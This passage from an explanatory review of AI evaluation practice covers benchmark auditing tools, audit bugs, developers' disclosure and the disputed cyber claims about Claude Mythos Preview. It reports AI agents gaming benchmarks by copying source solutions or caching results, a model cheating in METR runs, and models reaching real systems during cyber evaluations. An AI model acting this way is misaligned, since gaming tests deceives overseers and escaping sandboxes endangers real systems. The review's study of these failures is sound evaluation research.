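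Reading the records may also bias the auditor, which may be quicker to call a task broken if it can see that the models failed it. The researchers tested whether the models' failures were driving the extra findings and report that they weren't. Average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 9.9% and 9.6% after the researchers removed the flagged tasks, but the size of the rise shouldn't count as evidence that the flags are right, because dropping tasks that models fail raises their scores whether or not the tasks are faulty.

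### Checking runs automatically

A sound task can still produce a misleading score if the agent finds a way around it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built a tool called HackDetect that looks for this in stored runs. It works as follows:

1. It collects the task specification, the trace of what the agent did, the agent's submission and the score.
2. From the specification, it works out what the task was meant to measure, what the agent was allowed to use and what should have stayed hidden.
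3. A filter picks out events in the trace that might matter, such as the agent opening a private folder. The filter deliberately picks too many.
4. A judge model, GPT-5.5 by default, examines one event at a time. It has to establish that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. It can read the stored files but can't run anything.
5. The tool then checks the judge's citations and rejects any that point to an event, file or line that doesn't exist.
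6. If there is a score for the same task without the shortcut, the tool subtracts it from the score with the shortcut to get the inflation.

An agent that opens a hidden file but never uses it doesn't count as a case. An empty submission that gets full marks, as happened on the benchmark WildClawBench, does count, because the score is wrong even though the agent exploited nothing. In a test constructed for the study, an agent's program stored its results during an untimed warm-up and looked them up during the timed part, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is an ordinary programming technique, so a reviewer who saw only the submitted code would have had little reason to object.

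HackDetect found problems in 431 of 2,385 runs (18%), but this isn't an estimate of how common shortcuts are. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the flagged runs, and in most of these the agent found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. The researchers audited only the 494 of 960 Frontier Science runs that had passed, and for five other benchmarks they audited runs that already looked suspicious. The inflation figures range from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 and come from only five cases with a usable comparison score.

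People labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 runs that had copied a source, a recall of 0.76. It also flagged two of the 12 honest runs, so 29 of its 31 flags were correct, a precision of 0.94. That precision depends on how common copying was in the sample. If only one run in a hundred had copied a source, about 95% of the flags would be false alarms at the same error rates.

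Those error rates don't necessarily apply elsewhere. HackDetect flagged none of the 820 runs in five other groups, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been near two in 12. An evaluator who wants to use such a tool on hacking tests would need to label some hacking runs first, because neither set of runs shows how it would perform on them.

### The auditor as another judge model

Both tools rely on a language model's judgement, and judge models make systematic mistakes, so auditors may only have moved the problem from the evaluation to the judge. Parts of the validation have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues used another judge model to decide whether a finding matched a known fault. HackDetect's default judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the two models whose Frontier Science runs the researchers audited.

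The objection is much stronger against an audit that finds nothing than against one that finds a fault. A reader can only agree or disagree with a judge model's score of seven out of ten for an attack plan. But when an auditing agent reports that a test imports a function missing from the description, it cites the file, so a programmer can confirm the fault in a minute without trusting the agent. People can rule out false alarms this way, but when the agent misses a fault, they have no citation to check. HackDetect's automatic citation check is a weaker safeguard because it confirms only that the cited line exists, not that it supports the accusation.

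In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers called 49 more of the same 286 tasks broken than the agents' review did, which gives some idea of how much the agents miss. The largest gap was in weak tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their own view, so the two reviews might have agreed less if they had been fully separate.

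So an AI audit is good for finding possible problems for people to check, but an audit that finds none is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Faults in the audit itself

Audits are also software, and their bugs can go unnoticed as easily as a benchmark's. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, document what went wrong in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They planned to edit the test questions in two ways. Some edits would change only the format or phrasing, which shouldn't affect the score, and others would change the substance, which should affect it on most of the benchmarks. A benchmark whose score changes more under the first kind of edit than the second is probably measuring the wrong thing.

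They describe five classes of failure, none of them visible in the final numbers:

- **Edits that never arrived.** One type of edit changed a setting that the scoring code didn't read. On two benchmarks, the model received exactly the same prompt before and after every one of these edits, so the benchmark appeared perfectly stable.
- **Unreadable answers.** A script could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Edits that changed the model's writing style therefore changed the score.
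- **Scoring that doesn't follow the benchmark's rules.** On a test of social stereotypes, a model appeared to score 99%, which looked like excellent fairness. The software had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the 99% meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
- **Broken error bars.** The software resampled the original and edited questions separately, although they came in pairs, which made the uncertainty look larger.
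- **A ratio that means different things on different benchmarks.** On a bias test, a fair model's answers shouldn't change when the question swaps one social group for another. The audit's ratio would report this ideal behaviour as a lack of sensitivity.

The team introduced one of the scoring faults while fixing an earlier bug. The fix was to read the probabilities that the model assigned to two possible answers, but the new code retrieved only the 50 most likely words, and for most questions neither answer was among them. The software then defaulted to the more common label every time. As a result, the measured effect of reformatting a question was exactly zero, which is the result an auditor hopes for. The team noticed the fault only because it looked at the stored probabilities for individual questions.

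Li and colleagues tested two models on the five benchmarks, and none of the ten combinations reached the status they call confirmatory. None could have, because a combination had to pass six checks, and two were still proposals that the team hadn't fully implemented. Six combinations passed every check that was in place, but three used a scorer that nobody had validated, and one used a benchmark that didn't suit the audit's ratio. Of the four that didn't pass, two failed a numerical check, and in the other two the format and phrasing edits changed text that the scorer didn't read. Both models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the team used one random seed and 200 questions per benchmark. The study proves that these failures can happen to a careful team, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

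Their main recommendation is that auditors publish a history of their own bugs. Each entry would give the wrong number a reader would have seen, how the team found the bug, whether an earlier repair introduced it, and how much the result changed after it was fixed. That seems a modest request for any audit a regulator might rely on. Without the history, an outsider who sees a clean final number can't tell whether the pipeline was repaired or has faults nobody has found.

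### Recalculating and searching old runs

Auditors can settle some questions from stored run records without rerunning the model. In March 2026, METR corrected the modelling behind its time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The error was in a calculation applied to every model's results, so it distorted many published figures at once, and one repair could correct them all.

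METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, a choice that no repair to the evaluation can remove. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours under a third scoring rule. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust. Cheating is a failure for someone asking whether the model can do long tasks as instructed, but someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal could reasonably want to know how often the cheating worked. Because METR gave all three figures, readers can apply their own rule.

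Rare events in stored runs are harder to find than common benchmark faults. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cyber evaluations and disclosed on 30 July 2026 that it had found three cases in which models had reached real systems. If each case were a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have had to read around 63% of the runs, or 89,000. Spot checks work for finding a fault that affects a third of the tasks, but they're close to useless for events this rare, which require a search of the whole archive.

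The evaluations involved dated back to April, so the earliest evidence had been in the logs for at least three months before the disclosure. Outsiders didn't have those logs. People can use layered records to trace faults, but only if they have the records and a reason to search them.

The same episode supports the worry about shared layers. Irregular, which builds cyber tests for AI developers, traced its customers' publicly disclosed incidents to one scenario. A reader who treated the disclosures as separate evidence of how often models escape their test environments would have counted one faulty scenario several times. Each developer could find the fault in its own logs, but it took Irregular to establish that they were all reporting the same fault.

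## Surveys of what developers disclose about their evaluations

Outsiders can look for faults like these only if evaluators release their records, or at least describe what they ran. Several research groups have read developers' documents to find out how much developers release.

### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these surveys, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. These cover evaluations along with many other topics, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on the economy. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

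Wan and colleagues asked the companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which the researchers attribute largely to effort. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it didn't submit a report.

The average score was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy, because the researchers also rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Better evidence of growing secrecy comes from companies that stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer publishes how much computing power it used for training.

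Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report plenty of evaluation results but too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Without that information, an outsider who suspects that a model memorised a hacking challenge can't determine whether it did, unless the model recites the solution.

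A company can also do well in one survey and badly in another, because running many tests is different from explaining them to the public. OpenAI came fifth among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three of its editions. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, because of its broad suite of evaluations and varied external testing.

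*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated what companies promise to do in 12 published safety frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

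One of the 65 criteria concerns third-party replication of evaluations, but the total score gives little information about any single criterion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, a finding that is more useful to anyone contesting a verdict. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so a critic can't prove that a result exceeds the accepted level of risk.

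Scoring involved judgement, but Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores. The scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

### What twelve benchmark papers leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) is a much smaller study that looked at individual tests. It audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer or short programming tests. Before the audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and after an afternoon of reading they still couldn't tell which to cite.

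They scored each paper on whether it disclosed five fields, which were the benchmark used, the harness (in their usage, the scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment), the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. A field gets 1 if the paper or its code repository discloses it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The overall score is the average of the fields that apply.

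The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the tokens, time or money its runs used, so a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt or the best of a thousand. None fully specified its harness either. Full credit for that requires a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents of a container image. This is a strict standard, but a weaker identifier can later point to different software, as the label on Inspect's default image can.

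One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the decisions were debatable. The original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it tests models directly, without a scaffold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor might have marked the field as not applicable, which would have removed it from the average and raised the paper's overall score by a quarter. Part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.66 may also exist because the agent papers have more to describe.

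### Do the results support the verdict?

A developer can list every setting without explaining why the scores imply that its model is safe. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made this his main complaint about the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of his examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is OpenAI's biological testing of its o3 model.

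OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats, which would have put them over its High threshold. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation. OpenAI didn't explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was still below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

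There may have been a good explanation, since a model can beat experts on written questions and still be of little use to a novice who has never handled the equipment. If OpenAI had argued this, critics would have had a specific claim to test, for example by giving novices the model in a laboratory. Stein-Perlman's criticism means that the published results gave readers little reason to believe o3 wasn't dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the model was dangerous.

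Stein-Perlman also thinks that companies underestimate their models through weak elicitation. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On a set of similar tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. His complaint about missing explanations is better supported, since anyone can check it by reading the reports.

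### STREAM and its grades

Two months later, a group including researchers from METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a reporting standard that covers both complaints. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six groups, for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The group first consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

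| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, any result that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | Number of questions, how the grading criteria were written, whether anyone compared the judge model with other graders |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and sampling |
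| Performance | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts scored and who they were, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion, time available to consider the results before release, notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For example, a developer earns half a point for stating what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and a whole point if it also states whether it registered that interpretation in advance. Graders apply most criteria to every test separately and the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM measures how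 well tests are reported, so a badly designed test could get full marks.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. For Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, the highest count on any test was 11 of 23, and for Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including sample questions, full elicitation details and a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had also found the last of these missing.

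For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and all three researchers then settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object to the grades. All three had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had written their reports before it existed, so the grades measure how far practice was from a new standard, not whether companies broke an agreed one. Reed and colleagues chose reports among the most detailed available, which favours the companies.

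Their best example of why such details matter is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version where the model picks one right answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran a harder version that requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not that an easier format might hide an improvement.

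STREAM mostly concerns the test, but readers also need to know about the evaluators. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model.

### Later reports and Anthropic's advice

Some documents from 2026 are easier to challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case on misaligned behaviour into numbered claims, so a critic can attack one claim and work out which conclusions depend on it. It also has sections on the argument's limitations and on what the company redacts. SecureBio reports that it tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off, so readers know that the filter didn't lower the scores.

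The thresholds haven't become much clearer, at least in biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's November 2026 decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second biological threshold, but he asks what kind of higher number would have crossed it. These few documents show that better reporting is possible, but not how common it has become.

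*Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic's advice for other evaluators, defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of specific capabilities. A model that refused every request for an attack plan might do well on a propensity test even if it could write an excellent plan.

The advice on grading and documentation is still relevant to capability tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends validating judge models against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting configurations so others can reproduce the results. STREAM includes much the same recommendations. Business Standard reports that Anthropic fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. This rule resembles the one in the invented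 intrusion test, which counts a challenge as solved if any of five runs succeeds.

### Are the most consequential claims the least reproducible?

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that most machine learning researchers expect more disclosure when a claim matters more, but that this relationship is often reversed for safety claims about the most capable models. They rate five kinds of claim for reproducibility. They rate ordinary image-recognition results, which have public code, model weights and test sets, as highly reproducible, and the conclusions about large-scale risk in a developer's model report as near zero.

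The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not counts from a sample of claims, and they draw partly on indexes that score companies. The pattern is plausible, since the other surveys also found that developers leave out much of what a second team would need to reproduce an evaluation. But a claim's importance may not be the cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit found less disclosure for agent benchmarks than for simpler ones, even though most agent benchmarks test everyday work such as programming or using websites. Dangerous-capability tests may be hard to reproduce partly because they have many layers to document.

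Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list each safety claim in a paper and assign it to one of three tiers:

- **Public.** This is the default. The authors release the prompts, code, marking guides and model versions, with enough instructions to rerun the test, and the claim gets full empirical weight.
- **Controlled.** If publication would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers saw. The claim has strong but qualified support.
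- **Restricted.** If even confidential review isn't feasible, the authors have to explain why. They can mention the result as context, but not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold.

Reviewers can reject the authors' choice of tier, which makes it harder to hide ordinary test data behind a claim of danger.

### The case for secrecy

The arguments against publication are strongest for the most important tests, and a developer can't take back what it has published. A novice could learn from a biological test with reference answers which steps tend to fail and how experts fix them. Removing the answers may not be enough, because an attacker can still learn from the choice of questions where the difficulties are. Elicitation methods carry a similar risk, because a scaffold that helps an evaluator get better attacks out of a model will probably help a criminal do the same.

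Publication can also ruin a test. Models trained on SWE-bench Verified's problems could recite some of the fixes, and a developer whose biology questions leaked into training data would have to pay experts to write new ones. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable. A company that publishes months of work on a scaffold gives it to competitors who may publish nothing in return.

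These are good reasons to withhold a question about a dangerous pathogen, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of questions, the margin of error, the experts' scores or the result that would have changed the verdict. Reed and colleagues note that developers could take some of the missing details from a benchmark's original paper. Even for private tests, they recommend publishing one sample question with the most sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

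Controlled review of material that really is sensitive protects fairly well against attackers and contaminated training data, as long as the reviewers keep the files secure. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, with logs of who opened which files. Reviewers would have to stand aside if they had collaborated with the developer in the past five years. Controlled review protects trade secrets less well, because reviewers will still remember a developer's methods when they change jobs.

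Capacity is a bigger problem. The pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle, and the researchers admit that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. The rules would also apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, so they wouldn't cover a developer that announces its verdict in a system card.

Controlled review also lets only the panel audit a claim. Everyone else gets the panel's statement and can't check the layer they suspect. The first reviewers of SWE-bench Verified missed serious faults, but anyone could look for them later because the tasks were public. Nobody outside a confidential panel could look for similar faults that the panel missed. Some tests might be too sensitive even for a panel, and Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of live tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their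 rule would stop authors from using such a test in a paper to justify a release, but it wouldn't stop the release.

### What the law requires

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories have to give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks. They also send the Office a report on each covered model, including its evaluations, but the public may get only a summary.

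California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety protocols. Neither law gives the public a right to see the prompts, scoring scripts or run records.

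The document that contains a promise can also matter. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic distinguishes the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy presumably doesn't incur the California fine.

### Disclosure and accuracy

None of these surveys compared disclosure scores with the results of rerunning the tests, so they don't show whether well-documented evaluations are more accurate. SWE-bench Verified was both public and faulty, and a developer could run an excellent biology test but publish only one sentence about it. A low disclosure score therefore gives outsiders less reason to trust a developer's denial that its model has a capability, but it isn't evidence that the model has it.

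## Disputed claims about cyber and biological capabilities

Outsiders can seldom test a developer's claim about a dangerous capability. They had an unusually good chance to do so in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). But it also published a technical account of what the model had done, and within two days a security company had tested parts of that account with small models that anyone could use.

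### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

To break into a system through its software, an attacker needs a flaw and a way to use it. Finding flaws is called vulnerability discovery, and turning a known flaw into a working attack is called exploit development. A model can be good at the first and poor at the second. Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 this way a month earlier.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed a large advance in both finding and exploiting software flaws. They wrote that, when a user told it to, Mythos Preview could find and then exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also reported thousands of other flaws of high or critical severity.

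Anthropic's team put a program and its source code in a container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a flaw. The team started each run from a different file, taking the files the model had ranked as most promising first, and used a final run to filter out trivial findings. In about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, the model found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems.

Anthropic directly compared Mythos Preview's exploit development with that of its earlier models. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. In another test, Anthropic ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while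 Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets.

Outsiders could check the few flaws that maintainers had already patched. More than 99% were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld their details. For some of these it published a hash, a short string calculated from a document, and promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Readers can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April, but a match doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

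The figure of thousands also depends on an extrapolation. Human experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if this rate holds for the rest, more than a thousand further flaws are critical. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the reviewers, so the 198 reports may not be typical.

### AISLE's test and the patched code

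AISLE is a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took two of Anthropic's best-known examples, isolated the code that contained each flaw, and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them with downloadable weights. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the full chain of reasoning, another worked out part of it, and one declared the code secure.

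Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system built around the model, which is what AISLE sells. Readers soon objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models. A commenter on the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. Fort makes a similar point in his caveats, where he treats the results as an upper limit on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan because they were given the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint.

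Chase Brower raised a more damaging challenge. He gave one of the models the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran the patched and unpatched versions through its models three times each and published the results as an update on 9 April. The table leaves out one model that completed fewer runs.

| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the patched version |
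|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The six models flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs and the patched code in 12 of 18. Three of them flagged both versions every time, so their verdicts alone don't help distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. The models' explanations are somewhat more informative, because in the original test most models identified the actual mistake in the code.

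A scanner with this false-alarm rate would be useless without a good filter. If one function in a thousand has a flaw, and the scanner flags that one and two-thirds of the others, a maintainer gets about 667 reports, only one of them real. AISLE measured the rate on a single patched function, which differs from the vulnerable version by one added check. The rate on ordinary code may therefore be much lower, but one function is too small a sample to tell.

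Fort called Brower's challenge a fair test and argued that the false alarms strengthen his case for a good system around the model. That argument is reasonable, but most people took away a different claim, and "eight out of eight" stayed at the top of the post. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes. Several of those anecdotes involved working exploits, which AISLE never tried to build. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted the post.

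AISLE later answered the objection about isolated code with a tool that scans a whole codebase. *System Over Model* reports that the tool detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, with models as small as the smallest in the first experiment. The tool also found new flaws in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. AISLE released the tool's code, so others can measure its false alarms.

### Replications that left more of the search to the model

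Vidoc Security, which also has a product to sell, gave a harder task to two publicly available models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, running in an open-source coding agent. Each model received a file known to contain a flaw, divided it into chunks, and sent a separate agent to examine each chunk. The file with the FreeBSD flaw had 42 chunks. The agents could read the rest of the project, but nobody told them which chunk contained the flaw.

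Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports three runs each of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on five cases. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Neither model fully reproduced the findings in FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, another cryptography library. That is five full reproductions out of ten model-case pairings, fewer than the title suggests. Vidoc also didn't attempt Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit, and says its result doesn't show that public models could build one.

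The choice of scaffold seems to have mattered a great deal. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos, using one fixed protocol and also giving each model the right file. Claude Opus 4.7 found only the FreeBSD flaw, and only once. Kimi K2 submitted many candidates but found none of the flaws. Yet the older Opus 4.6 had found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all of Vidoc's runs. Vidoc split the file into chunks, which forced the model to look at every part and may explain some of the difference. However, the two tests also differ in other ways, and Vidoc itself judged which runs succeeded.

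An open-weight model in a more elaborate scaffold has also found a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had reported first. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that its agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, took 2.25 hours to find it.

These replications are fairly good evidence that public models could find some of the flaws Anthropic showcased. They are weaker evidence that the models can discover flaws in general, because the experimenters chose known flaws from Anthropic's published successes and, in the Vidoc and benchmark tests, told the model which file to read. A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and the public models the same unexamined codebases and budget, but neither AISLE nor Vidoc ran Mythos Preview in its test.

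### What happened with curl

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the model on curl and sent him a report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), his security team found that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

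Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. His result is useful because curl's maintainers, who weren't selling a scanner, decided which findings were real. But it has limited bearing on Anthropic's main claims. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos scanned code with the easier flaws removed. The scan also didn't test exploit development, and Stenberg acknowledged that the model might be much better at other things.

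The order was reversed in August, when Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws in curl and AISLE then submitted 29 reports. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Mythos's earlier findings had already been fixed this time, so Fort's score of "six to zero" doesn't compare the systems from an equal start. It does show that flaws remained when Mythos could find none. Stenberg (2026) announced in October that the next release would fix 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them rated high. He didn't say who or what had found them, and some may be in code written after the August scans.

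### Seven months ahead, but only in one skill

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index and fitted a trend to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend predicted for about seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months).

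The index is not fully independent of the companies it compares, because some scores come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports. Epoch AI also had to estimate how many tasks in some benchmarks are solvable. For ExploitGym, it treats 65% as the highest possible score, though it found that any cap of 50% or more gives a similar result. Still, results on new benchmarks from other groups support the same conclusion as Anthropic's Firefox figures, and none of the challengers produced evidence against those figures.

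Epoch AI found no benchmark for vulnerability discovery that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at the number of high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This supports Anthropic less strongly than it appears to, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. A better model and a bigger search would both raise the count, and their effects can't be separated using the public figures. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That fits AISLE's experience with patched code, where the small models struggled to tell real flaws from imaginary ones.

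### Two checkpoints under one name

Some people who disagreed about Mythos Preview were talking about different versions of it. Anthropic had an early internal checkpoint and a stronger one, which it gave to Glasswing partners on 7 April. Outside evaluators published results for both under the same name. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, so anyone who relied on that checkpoint's results had good reason to call Mythos Preview unexceptional.

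The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s results on The Last Ones changed in the same way. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint it tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. Whether Mythos Preview appeared equal to GPT-5.5 or well ahead of it on this test therefore depended on the checkpoint.

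The evidence for a real difference between the two checkpoints is good, although three extra successes in ten attempts could alone easily be luck. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's benchmarks also show a difference between the two versions.

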